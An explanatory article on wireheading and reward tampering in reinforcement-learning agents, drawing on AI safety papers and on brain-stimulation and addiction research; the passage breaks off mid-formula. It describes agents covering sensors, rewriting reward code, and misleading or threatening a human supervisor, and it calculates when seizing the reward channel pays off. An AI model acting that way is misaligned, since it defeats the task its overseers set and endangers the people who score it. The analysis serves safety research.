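# Wireheading in learning agents: when the reward signal becomes the objective

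## What does it mean for an agent to take over its own signal?

A learning agent is wireheading when it raises or satisfies its own reward signal directly, instead of bringing about the state of the world that the signal stands for. Larry Niven coined the word in a 1969 science fiction novella, *Death by Ecstasy*, for people with an implant that sends current into the brain's pleasure centre. Most wireheads in his stories die because they stop looking after themselves. In experiments in the 1950s, rats had already pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Artificial intelligence researchers later applied the word to machines, whose reward signal is a number instead of an electric current.

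### How a reward steers an agent

The machines discussed here learn by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The part that makes decisions is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and one step later it receives a reward, which is a single number. The reward function is the rule or program that computes this number, and the reward signal is the stream of numbers that reaches the agent. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its way of choosing actions, to increase total reward over the long run.

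*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an office-cleaning robot in many of its examples. Suppose that such a robot has a camera as its dirt sensor and that a small program counts the messes in the picture. On every step the robot receives −1 for each mess in view, so the most it can get is 0, when the picture shows no messes. The designers want the cause behind the signal, a clean office, but the robot gets only the count.

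Later rewards usually weigh less than earlier ones. If R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on are the rewards on the coming steps, the agent tries to maximise

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a mess that stays in view forever costs the robot 10 in all, so a few steps of mopping are well worth the trouble.

The robot does not know such totals beforehand, so it estimates the reward still to come from a given situation or action. This estimate is called the value. The robot learns values by comparing what it expected with what it got. Suppose it stands at the kitchen door and values that position at −12. It goes in, receives a reward of −2, and reaches a situation that it values at −5. This gives a new estimate for the doorway of −2 + 0.9 × (−5), or −6.5. The gap of 5.5 between the new estimate and the old one is the prediction error. The robot moves its old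 estimate part of the way towards the new one, perhaps by a tenth of the gap, to −11.45. The calculation includes the reward the robot received, whatever produced it, but no measure of the dirt itself.

Some agents learn only values of this kind, while others also learn an explicit model of how the environment responds to their actions and use it to plan. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, call the first kind model-free and the second model-based. They add that the distinction is less clear in theory, because a model-free agent may build an implicit model while learning good values. A model-free robot would have to cover its camera by accident at least once before it could learn that doing so leads to reward, whereas a model-based robot could work this out in advance.

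Textbook reinforcement learning places the computation of reward outside the agent, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. This separation is a mathematical convention, and it may not hold for a physical robot. Amodei and colleagues point out that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, must be computed by physical hardware, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with a broad enough range of actions can tamper with that hardware.

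### A robot with three messes in view

Suppose there are three messes and each takes two steps to mop up. If the robot does nothing, its discounted total is −30. If it cleans, the count goes 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and then 0, and its total is about −7.8. The reward signal improves here because there are fewer messes, as the designers hoped.

The robot can also throw a sheet over the messes. The camera and the counting program work as before, but the office is still dirty. This is reward hacking, a wide class of cases where an agent gets high reward in ways the designer did not intend. Amodei and colleagues give several more examples for the same robot, depending on what the designers reward. A robot that earns reward for each mess it cleans may make messes. If the designers notice that a hard-working robot uses a lot of bleach, and reward it for the amount it uses, it may pour bleach down the drain.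 Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Everitt and Hutter treat an agent that short-circuits its reward signal as a rather extreme instance of Goodhart's law.

The robot can also put a cap over its lens, which takes one step and brings a reward of 0 from then on, better than −7.8. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this input tampering. The agent leaves the reward function unchanged but alters the relationship between the function's input and the facts that matter for the task. Some changes to that relationship are harmless, such as when the robot turns its head to do its job, so the definition covers only changes beyond the range the designers allowed for. One of their hypothetical cases is a self-driving car that exploits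 a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and then stops driving.

A more capable robot might rewrite the counting program so that it gives a reward of +1,000 for any picture. This is reward-function tampering, and it lets the reward exceed its previous maximum of zero. Existing software can allow such tampering. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves in the game, and Everitt and colleagues note that a capable agent could use it to maximise the score directly.

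Finally, suppose a caretaker scores the office every evening and the reward program adjusts itself to the scores. Now the robot can gain by misleading or threatening the caretaker. Amodei and colleagues consider this especially worrying, because a human in the reward loop gives the agent a reason to coerce or harm that person. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering and classify it as reward-function tampering, since the scores shape the reward function. A commenter on *Defining AI wireheading*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, instead lists the user's preferences as a separate target, alongside the reward function and the observations. That seems more useful, if only because securing the reward program does not protect the caretaker.

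The last three of these acts are technically called reward tampering, which covers most of what people mean by wireheading in machines. The sheet is harder to classify because it lies in the room, not on the camera, yet changes how dirt appears in the picture. A real robotic gripper raised a similar difficulty when it learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) lists this as ordinary reward hacking, but by Everitt and colleagues' test it looks a lot like input tampering.

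A robot that covers its lens earns no more than it would for a clean office. It only stops a penalty, as someone can stop a smoke alarm by taking out the battery while the fire burns. The word "wireheading" tends to hide this kind of failure, in which the signal goes quiet instead of shooting up. It is harder to spot, because a good day's cleaning would also produce a log full of zeros. Limiting the size of the reward does not help much. Amodei and colleagues suggest capping rewards as a defence against strategies with extreme payoffs, but concede that a cap cannot stop the robot from closing its eyes.

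### Where wireheading stops

In his post, Armstrong tries to define which of these cases count as wireheading. He imagines an AI that controls the weather and earns reward for raising air pressure. The AI might rewrite its internal reward counter, alter the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who decide what goes on the wire. It might also seize the world's barometers and set them to read high, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in extra air. Armstrong calls all of these clear wireheading. But if the AI fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the pressure really does go up. Armstrong does not count this as wireheading, although it is a disaster and a failure of alignment (the AI's goal differs from what people wanted).

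Scale distinguishes the cases. On Armstrong's definition, an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards the real goal, it manipulates "some narrow measurement channel" that is meant to measure the goal but will fail to do so afterwards. A counter, a wire, a committee of frightened people and the air around a barometer are all narrow compared with the atmosphere, whereas the carbon dioxide is on the same scale as the atmosphere.

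A definition of wireheading that depends on size will have borderline cases, and Armstrong gives an example. If the domes grow and merge until a single dome encloses the planet, pumping in air becomes a reasonable way of doing the job, so at some point during that growth the behaviour stops being wireheading. One commenter objects that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. That may be right about what an optimiser would build, but the word is still vague.

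Under this definition, whether something counts as wireheading also depends on what somebody wanted. If two programs compete for the highest score and nobody cares how they get it, taking over the scoreboard is a legitimate way to win. The definition excludes much reward hacking too. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. Armstrong thinks this is probably not wireheading, because the agent was meant to hit targets and the world of the game is small. The same endless loop in SimCity, where the score represents the health of a whole city, would be closer to wireheading.

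Another commenter doubted that the boundary between wireheading and ordinary reward hacking matters, since the cure for every version is a reward that matches the real goal. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* argues that the remedies differ: ordinary reward hacking calls for a better-specified reward, while wireheading calls for designs in which the agent cannot come to control its reward signal. The robot example supports this, because a better rule for counting messes does little once the lens is covered, and nothing once the robot can rewrite the rule. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also sorts reward hacking by remedy, but it separates flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment. Designers have to change what they reward in the first case, and fix bugs or add missing constraints in the second. The paper calls this boundary fuzzy because the reward and environment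 together specify the task.

The term "wireheading" has no settled meaning. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) treats "wireheading" and "reward tampering" as two names for direct manipulation of the reward channel. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists them as separate categories and uses "wireheading" only for an agent that modifies its own processing of reward. Hibbard (2013) raised a different difficulty in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, which is that some theoretical agents have no reward signal, so nothing in them corresponds exactly to the current in the rat's brain.

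### Six places to interfere

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did much to turn this from a theoretical question into a machine learning topic. It presented reward hacking as one of five practical research problems, described it as a generalisation of wireheading, and traced it to general causes that would get worse as agents and their environments grew more complex. Amodei and colleagues also complained that most work on the problem had been theoretical, and asked for experiments that could induce reward hacking.

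Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, supplied some, along with a finer map of the targets. They followed the path from the world to the reward, using causal diagrams, and asked where an agent could break in. With the cleaning robot in the main role, the map looks like this:

| Target | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Reward signal | Writes the highest possible number into the memory slot that holds its reward |
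| Reward function | Replaces the reward program with one that pays the maximum in every state |
| Observation | Swaps the incoming picture for the best-paying picture |
| Observation function | Alters the camera or its software so that every room looks clean |
| Belief | Edits its stored estimate of the office to "clean" |
| Belief update | Changes the routine that revises its beliefs, so that any evidence points to a clean office |

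Which of these actions raise the robot's reward depends on what the reward function reads. If it read the state of the office directly, the robot would gain nothing by tampering with pictures, and only the actions in the top two rows would raise its reward. In practice it reads observations, so the actions in the next two rows can raise it too. One proposed fix bases the reward on the robot's beliefs about the office. The robot would then gain nothing by closing its eyes, because a sensible reasoner does not conclude from darkness that the floor is clean. But the beliefs are also stored in memory, and Majha and colleagues could not rule out that the robot would edit them. The table has no row for the caretaker because their setup assumes that no human adjusts the reward after launch.

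The experiments used small grid worlds, 7 to 20 squares on a side, and a scaled-down version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans for the greatest expected reward with unlimited computing power. The agent could look for tiles that dispensed reward, or step on a blue tile that corrupted one of the targets. In one version, the blue tile set every later reward to about 10¹⁶. The experiments covered the top four rows of the table, and in each case the simulated agent took the blue tile. Agents that planned far enough ahead took it consistently, but those with little computing power sometimes missed it. The tile was put there for this purpose, so these runs provide little evidence about whether an agent would discover such an opening in a world that wasn't designed to contain one.

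Majha and colleagues also offer a formal definition that compares an agent that can reach its own parts with one that cannot. The first is vulnerable to wireheading if the two agents have different policies available to them. They admit that this may include some welcome behaviour, such as an agent improving its own observation function. For example, the definition would include a robot that wiped a smear off its lens as well as one that capped the lens.

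*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) observes that in most work on wireheading, exploiting the reward channel is the best available policy by the measure the agent is optimising, and the open question is whether the agent will find that policy.

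## What do brain stimulation and addictive drugs show?

In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, noticed that a rat kept returning to the part of its enclosure where they had passed a current through an electrode in its septal area, a region deep in the forebrain. They then gave rats a lever that switched on a short burst of current, and the rats learned to press it. One animal in their 1954 paper pressed about 740 times an hour while the lever worked, and hardly at all after the current was cut. When a rat presses a lever for food, the signal that rewards the pressing starts with food in its mouth. In this experiment the current produced the signal directly, without any food.

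In later experiments, the effect depended heavily on where the electrode was placed. With electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger and other drives, rats pressed the lever several thousand times an hour for days. In a 48-hour test, Olds found that rats with hypothalamic electrodes kept going until they were exhausted, while rats with electrodes in the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, slowed sharply after four to eight hours. Rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, and tolerated stronger shocks for stimulation than for food.

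Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats one hour a day with two levers, one for food and one for brain stimulation, and no other chance to eat. Rats with hypothalamic electrodes spent the hour on stimulation, to the point of starvation. The feeding schedule contributed to this result, because an hour at the stimulation lever meant a day without food. The experiment shows that rats can prefer stimulation to food for an hour at a time, but not that they would starve if food were always available.

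Stimulation also differs from food in some odd ways. A meal makes a rat full, but hypothalamic stimulation doesn't seem to. Even a one-second delay between the press and the current reduces pressing. Trained rats often start a session slowly, and a free burst of stimulation from the experimenter gets them pressing again. Rats that work to turn the stimulation on will often also work to turn it off.

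A few people have also been able to stimulate their own brains. The psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients, and in 1972 he described a man, known as B-19, who reported pleasure, alertness and warmth. The man protested whenever staff took the control unit away and pleaded for a few more presses. Ethicists have since criticised experiments of this kind. In a case published in 1986, a woman who could adjust her own stimulator at home spent whole days stimulating herself, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. These two cases show that compulsive self-stimulation can happen in people, but not how often it does. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, the neuroscientist A. David Redish (2021) points out that the most reinforcing stimulation in Heath's studies was not always the most pleasant.

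### Dopamine as a teaching signal

Rewarding brain stimulation releases dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain midbrain neurons produce. So do cocaine, amphetamine, nicotine and heroin, by different routes. In the early 1990s Wolfram Schultz's group recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that they fired a burst when a reward came as a surprise, but not when a cue had already predicted it. With training, the burst moved from the reward to the cue. If a predicted reward failed to arrive, the neurons paused. These recordings suggested that dopamine was not the pleasure signal researchers had long assumed it to be. In 1996 Read Montague and colleagues realised that the pattern matched the prediction error in temporal-difference learning, the method the cleaning robot at the kitchen door used to correct its estimate from −12 to −11.45.

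A stricter test uses an effect called blocking. Suppose an experimenter teaches an animal that a light means food, and then presents the light and a tone together before the same food. The animal learns little or nothing about the tone, because the light already predicts the food and there is no prediction error left to learn from. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010) reports that, after such training, dopamine neurons fired when a reward followed the blocked cue. They did not respond when no reward followed, as expected if the animal had predicted nothing.

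Recordings alone can't show that the burst causes the learning, so experimenters added the burst themselves, using light to activate dopamine neurons while an animal received a fully predicted reward. Deng, Song and colleagues (2023) report in *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* that this undid the blocking, so animals learned about the redundant cue. Other researchers now use the procedure to check that their stimulation works. In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, rats learned that one light meant a sucrose pellet and another a grain pellet. The experimenters then added a different sound to each light and stimulated dopamine neurons for one second as one of the two rewards arrived. The sound paired with the other reward served as the control.

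This experiment shows a teaching signal occurring without its usual cause more clearly than Olds and Milner's lever does. The animal got exactly the food it expected but learned as if the food had been better.

### A drug that prediction cannot cancel

In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, worked out what would happen to a temporal-difference learner if a drug raised dopamine directly. With an ordinary reward, the learned value rises until it matches the reward, at which point the error is zero and learning stops. Redish assumed that a drug brings an ordinary reward R, which prediction can cancel, and also a dopamine surge D, which it cannot:

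δ = max{ γ[R + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D }

Here δ is the prediction error, V(now) is the value of the situation that leads to the drug, V(next) is the value of the situation after taking it, and γ discounts for the delay between the two. The formula takes the larger of the two quantities in the brackets, so the error never falls below D. Each dose raises V(now) by ηδ, where η is the learning rate.

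This example uses a reward of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a D of 0.5, and ignores discounting and anything that happens after the dose. The first dose gives an error of 1.5 and raises the value from 0 to 0.15. The second gives an error of 1.35 and raises it to 0.285. After 11 doses the value has passed 1, the level at which learning from an ordinary reward of the same size would stop. From then on the error stays at 0.5, and each dose adds 0.05 to the value. A hundred more doses raise the value by 5, to about six times the drug's reward.

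Redish's own simulations used a much smaller surge, 0.025 against a reward of 1. Early on, the simulated agent takes the drug mainly because it is rewarding, and the compulsion builds up slowly. The agent will still choose an alternative reward if it is large enough, but the more experience the agent has had with the drug, the larger the alternative must be. Redish suggests that this may explain why vouchers help some cocaine users to abstain, and why they don't always work. In his simulations, raising the cost reduced drug-taking only about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of ordinary rewards. Eventually the agent chooses a smaller reward over a larger one. In the economic theory of rational addiction, by contrast, users maximise their own utility and stay addicted because quitting would make them worse off now but better off later.

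Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit. He reran the simulations with dopamine losing 1% of its effect after every dose, and found similar behaviour with finite values. In the example above, the surges could then never add more than about 5 in total. But the error still never reaches zero, which has testable consequences.

### How the model fared

One consequence is that a drug should produce two bursts of dopamine in a trained animal, one at the cue and another when the drug arrives, whereas an ordinary reward produces a burst only at the cue. Redish could already point to an experiment in which Phillips and colleagues had found both bursts in rats trained with cocaine. Later recordings complicated this somewhat, because the two bursts occurred in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine from the midbrain.

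Redish's model did worse on blocking. If cocaine always produces a positive error, a rat should keep learning about new cues even when an earlier cue already predicts the drug. But Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) found ordinary blocking in rats. Marks and colleagues (2010) tested a related prediction, that every further dose should make the drug more valuable. They trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the doses on the other. Redish's model predicted that the remaining lever would gain value, since even a small dose brings a surge, but the results did not fit this prediction. Other experiments suggest that cocaine use degrades the brain's error signals instead of inflating them.

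Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, argued that cocaine was a poor choice for the blocking test because it slows the removal of released dopamine but inhibits the firing of the neurons that release it, whereas nicotine strengthens their bursts. They fitted 134 rats with catheters and gave them either food pellets or infusions of nicotine. Over ten daily sessions, some rats in each group received the reward together with a first cue, a light or a tone, while the others received the cue and the reward at unrelated times. In four more sessions, all the rats received the reward with a second cue. Each rat then had two levers, one of which switched on the second cue. A rat that had learned nothing about that cue would press both levers equally.

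With food, rats that already had a reliable predictor made 59% of their presses on the lever for the second cue, against 69% for the other rats, so the first cue had blocked learning about the second. With nicotine, the figures were 57% and 55%, which are not significantly different. Jaffe and colleagues interpreted this as an absence of blocking. But neither nicotine group pressed for the second cue significantly more than chance, so there was hardly any learning for the first cue to block.

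Their stronger claim rests on the seven rats in the blocked nicotine group that had pressed most for the first cue. Their share of presses fell from 91% for the first cue to 74% for the second, which was not a statistically significant drop. In eight comparable rats given food, it fell from 92% to 66%, which was significant. With only seven animals, a real drop of 17 points can easily fail to reach significance, so this is weak evidence for Redish's statement in his 2021 review that the high responders behaved exactly as the model predicted.

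His broader defence is that most of the rats in these experiments were not addicted, and that the model may describe only addicted rats. That may be right, but it changes the theory. In the 2004 version, D comes from the chemistry of the drug, so every rat given the drug should show its effects. If only some do, much of the explanation lies in whatever makes those rats different.

### Habit against judgement

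In *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction*, Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009) propose that the brain measures each reward against a baseline that rises with long exposure to the drug. The learned prediction can then match the drug's reward signal, which allows cocaine to show blocking in their model.

The other repair is also meant to explain why people keep taking a drug that they want to give up. Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, assume that the brain represents an action at several levels, from an abstract plan such as making tea down to the movements of the hand. The abstract levels learn fast because they have few steps to evaluate. Each lower level then learns partly from the value learned by the level above it, through dopamine connections that run from the ventral striatum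 to the dorsal striatum, a region involved in habits.

Keramati and Gutkin add D to the error at each handover, but without the floor that Redish imposed. Without that floor, the value in the earlier example would level off at 1.5, where the shortfall of 0.5 cancels the surge. In the hierarchy, each level therefore settles D higher than the level above, and the bias accumulates on the way down. The simulation in *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) uses a reward of 10 and a D of 2. If there are five levels and the top one values the drug at 10, the bottom one values it at 18. If a punishment of 16 follows every dose, the top level comes to value the drug at −6, but the bottom level still values it at +2. All five levels would value an ordinary reward with the same punishment at −6.

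So the person judges the drug to be bad while the habit still favours it. The level with the more certain estimates governs behaviour. In the model, this is the abstract level at first and the habitual level after long practice, so punishment deters a new user but not an experienced one. Blocking is no longer a problem, because the error at each level reaches zero after enough training.

Some physiological evidence supports this account. Willuhn and colleagues gave rats cocaine for three weeks and measured the dopamine response to cues for the drug. The response appeared early in the ventral striatum, but in the dorsolateral striatum it appeared only after extensive training. It never developed there if the experimenters had damaged the ventral striatum on the same side. But Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that the training was too short to make the rats' drug-seeking compulsive, so the experiment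 bears on how the values might spread but doesn't show whether they produce the conflict.

But much drug-seeking doesn't look like habit. Redish gives the example of an addict who robs a shop to pay for drugs, which is not a well-practised routine. Levy (2014), in *Addiction as a disorder of belief*, adds that getting a drug may take a long series of planned steps, such as finding money, finding a dealer and driving somewhere private, and that addicts adjust these steps to risks and incentives. Levy concludes that addicts mostly don't act against their judgement at the time. In Levy's account, cues for the drug produce a large prediction error, which the brain reduces by changing the judgement, so the person swings between resolving to abstain and deciding that this occasion is worth it. Levy acknowledges that the underlying theory of the brain is still somewhat speculative.

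Keramati and Gutkin's account fits experiments in which addicts work hard for a drug that they themselves rate as worth little. Levy's fits the planning better. Each account could be true of different people, or of the same person on different days. In *A unified framework for addiction*, Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) treat addiction as a symptom that can arise from many weaknesses in how a brain makes decisions. These include a surge of dopamine, habits that form too fast, giving too little weight to the future, and false beliefs, such as a teenager's belief that smoking will make him attractive.

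### Wanting without liking

The phrase "pleasure centre" conflates two processes that Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call "wanting" and "liking". They filmed the faces of rats, which show recognisable expressions of pleasure and disgust, while changing the animals' brain chemistry. Drugs that acted on dopamine changed wanting, measured by how hard the rats would work for a reward, but did not change their expressions of liking. Drugs that acted on the brain's opioid system did change those expressions. Berridge and Robinson argue that addictive drugs can increase wanting far beyond any liking.

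Wanting in this sense is a pull that cues exert. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) describe this pull as magnet-like and stress that its strength depends on both what the animal has learned about the cue and the state of its brain when it meets the cue again. A change in brain state can therefore increase the pull without new learning, an effect that a model would leave out if it only stored values.

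In his 2004 paper, Redish says that his prediction error is not pleasure and that the value function is closer to wanting than to liking. This makes it easier to compare people with machines, since a reinforcement learner has values that guide its choices but needs nothing that corresponds to enjoyment. It also casts doubt on the popular picture of the blissful wirehead, even when the wirehead is a person.

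### Most users stop

Many people take addictive drugs often without losing control, so the drugs do not simply override the brain's values. According to Redish's 2021 review, most animals that learn to give themselves a drug stop when it becomes hard to get. A small proportion continue almost no matter how hard it becomes, and that proportion is similar to the proportion of human users who become addicted. Levy writes that most addicts eventually quit, apparently for ordinary reasons, once something sufficiently rewarding competes with the drug.

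The available alternatives matter a great deal in the laboratory too. A common way to measure how much a rat values cocaine is to require more lever presses for each successive dose, first one, then two, four and eight, until the rat gives up. By this measure, rats value cocaine more than the sweetener saccharin. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let rats choose between a cocaine lever and a saccharin lever, most chose saccharin.

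Redish thinks the two tests probably engage different decision systems, habit in the first and deliberation in the second. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* offers a simpler explanation: cocaine is a stimulant, so a recent dose makes a rat press more vigorously regardless of how much it values the next one. The experimenters trained 23 more rats and made them wait ten minutes after each reward, long enough for the stimulant effect to wear off. Willingness to work for cocaine fell to about the same level as for sweet water, which the delay did not affect. This resolves much of the contradiction, though equal effort for the two rewards still doesn't explain a clear preference for saccharin. A minority of rats do choose cocaine over saccharin, and these are the same animals that will endure a shock to get it.

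Social contact can also compete with cocaine. In *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction*, mice had learned to prefer a place where they had received cocaine. Four 15-minute meetings with another mouse in a different place reversed the preference, and four more cocaine sessions reversed it again. In an earlier experiment, four such meetings also abolished the preference in rats. These experiments measured where the animals chose to spend time, which is a weaker test than making them choose between a companion and a dose.

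Gambling poses a different problem for Redish's model because it puts no chemical into the brain. *Disordered gambling* notes that the model seems to imply that only drugs can cause addiction. Redish and colleagues later built a separate model of gambling, in which the agent learns value from its wins but treats a loss as evidence that it was in a different kind of situation, so losses never reduce the value of the bet. The agent overvalues gambling even though every payout is genuine, so an addiction-like pattern doesn't by itself show that something has interfered with the reward signal.

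### What carries over to machines

Experimenters can stimulate dopamine neurons to produce learning from a teaching signal whose usual cause is absent. This feature carries over most clearly to artificial agents, because the cleaning robot also learns from its reward regardless of what produced it.

However, Redish's drug and the robot's lens cap interfere with learning at different points. A robot that covers its lens, or writes +1,000 into its reward memory, falsifies the reward and then learns to predict the false reward correctly. With a reward of 1,000 on every step and a discount factor of 0.9, its value estimate climbs to 10,000, the prediction error falls to zero and learning stops. In Redish's model, the drug corrupts the prediction error itself, so the error never falls to zero, however high the value estimate rises. None of the six targets on Majha and colleagues' map is the prediction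 error. A machine that overwrote its error signal would be closer to Redish's addict, but it would receive no extra reward, so a machine that plans for reward would have no obvious reason to try.

Other features of addiction depend on the body. Receptors adapt to a drug, so users need more of it for the same effect (tolerance) and feel worse without it (withdrawal). Redish left both out of his 2004 model and still obtained something like compulsive use. A program has no receptors, and its reward signal can stay at the maximum indefinitely without losing its effect, unless the designers have given it internal needs that it can satisfy. Individual differences, such as those in rats' resistance to cocaine, may not apply to programs either, because copies of a trained program would all share the same weakness.

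Impairment is the feature of these cases most likely to mislead readers about machines. Niven's wireheads and Routtenberg and Lindy's rats were a danger mainly to themselves, because they neglected everything except the stimulation. A machine does not become worse at planning merely because it controls its reward signal, and it may need to plan well to keep that control. Levy's addicts, some of whom devise ingenious schemes to pay for the next dose, are a closer comparison than a starving rat.

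## Why would an ideal reward maximiser seize its reward channel?

Suppose the cleaning robot's designers rescale its reward to run from 0 to 1, and cleaning earns it 0.6 on every step. The robot can also break into the cabinet that houses its reward hardware. It earns nothing during the five steps this takes, then gives itself a reward of 1 on every later step. Over a horizon of H steps (the number of future steps the robot takes into account), cleaning earns 0.6H and breaking in earns H − 5. With a horizon of ten steps, the robot earns more by cleaning (6 against 5), but with a horizon of twenty it earns more by breaking in (15 against 12). The two totals are equal at 12.5 steps, so seizing the channel earns more whenever the horizon is 13 steps or longer.

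If honest work pays w per step and the seizure takes k steps, the break-even horizon is k/(1 − w):

| Honest reward per step | Steps needed to seize the channel | Break-even horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 125 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 500 |

Making the reward channel harder to seize and giving more reward for the intended task both increase how long an agent's horizon must be before seizing the channel is worthwhile. But as long as the intended task yields less than the maximum reward, an agent with a long enough horizon will get more total reward by seizing the channel.

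Discounting has much the same effect as a limited horizon. With no fixed end date and a discount rate of γ, honest work is worth 0.6/(1 − γ) and breaking in is worth γ⁵/(1 − γ). Breaking in is worth more when γ⁵ is greater than 0.6, which means a γ above about 0.903. The robot in the earlier examples had a γ of 0.9 and would narrowly favour honest work, which is worth 6, over breaking in, which is worth 5.9. With a γ of 0.99 it would break in, because breaking in is worth 95 and honest work is worth 60. It would accept up to 50 steps without reward to break in at a γ of 0.99, and up to 510 at a γ of 0.999.

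The break-in may also fail. Suppose it works with probability p, and people switch the robot off for good if it fails. Without discounting, breaking in is now worth p(H − 5). If p is 0.8, the break-even horizon rises from 12.5 steps to 20. If p is 0.6 or less, the robot never tries, however far ahead it looks. A weak robot with a long horizon therefore behaves well only while a break-in is too likely to fail.

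These sums describe an ideal reward maximiser, which learns, as well as the evidence allows, how its actions affect its rewards and then takes the actions with the highest expected total reward. No real system is an ideal maximiser, and whether trained systems pursue reward at all is a separate dispute. Everitt and Hutter argue that ideal agents are worth studying because the theory is powerful and consistent, and because any intelligent agent has an incentive to come closer to the ideal. They also warn against concluding too much about practical agents from such results.

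### The delusion box

According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI, the theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, would find ways to control its reward channel. The entry is named after a thought experiment that Ring and Orseau used in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) to compare several agents modelled on AIXI.

The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. Each action combines something the agent does in the world with a program it sends to the box. The program can replace any observation before it reaches the agent. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know beforehand that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider a box likely.

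Their reward seeker receives its reward as part of its observations, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever. If P is the probability that the box exists, using it is worth at least P × 1 per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, where r̄ is the average reward from honest work. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. If honest work yields 0.6, this threshold is about 71%. The threshold is based on the assumption that honest work would yield the full 1 in a world without a box, so the agent would probably switch sooner. Hibbard considers this agent a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's rat.

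An agent without a reward signal can also choose the box. Ring and Orseau's goal seeker scores one point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the point's value. If reaching the goal in the world takes ten steps but the box can convincingly fake success in three, the box is the better choice even if there is only a 1 in 128 chance that it exists. The prediction seeker scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It sets the box to produce something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, and blocks out the world, whose observations it might fail to predict.

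Only the knowledge seeker resists the box. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and a box that runs the agent's own program gives it no information about the world outside. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That recommendation is rather odd for most purposes, because an agent that seeks only knowledge has no particular reason to do other tasks, such as cleaning an office.

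Knowledge seekers can get stuck watching random noise. In the thesis *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) tested three AIXI-like knowledge seekers in a grid maze that contained a source of noise. Two of them sought observations they considered improbable, and they watched the noise instead of exploring. The third valued only changes in its beliefs, and it ignored the noise. Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker is closer to the first two, though their theoretical environments are deterministic programs, which contain no noise.

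Another of the demonstrations shows wireheading directly, in a maze with a reward dispenser and a blue tile much like those in Majha and colleagues' experiments. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches for the dispenser, as its designer would want, until the blue tile is within six steps. It then drops the search and heads straight for the tile. Afterwards, Aslanides writes, "every action is bliss", and the agent has no more incentive to do anything useful.

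### Why experience does not correct the mistake

A false reward is harder for a robot to detect than a false belief that a corridor is clean. It can check the corridor by going to look, but an ordinary reinforcement learner finds out what a situation is worth only by being in it and reading the reward there. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, point out that such a learner will therefore never observe anything that contradicts a hugely inflated reward. In their example, a household robot stands in the shower, where water short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The longer the robot stays, the more high readings it gets, and these seem to confirm that the shower is valuable.

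They make this precise by separating two rewards. Let Ṙ(s) be the true reward in situation s, and R̂(s) the reward that the agent observes there. A corruption function C turns one into the other:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

C leaves the reward unchanged in most places but changes every reward to 1 in the shower. The same notation can describe a bug in the reward program, a deceived supervisor or a hijacked reward channel.

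Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is the true reward that a policy misses compared with the best policy for someone who knew all the facts from the start. Write Reg(π) for the regret of policy π in the world where it does worst. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, then every policy π satisfies

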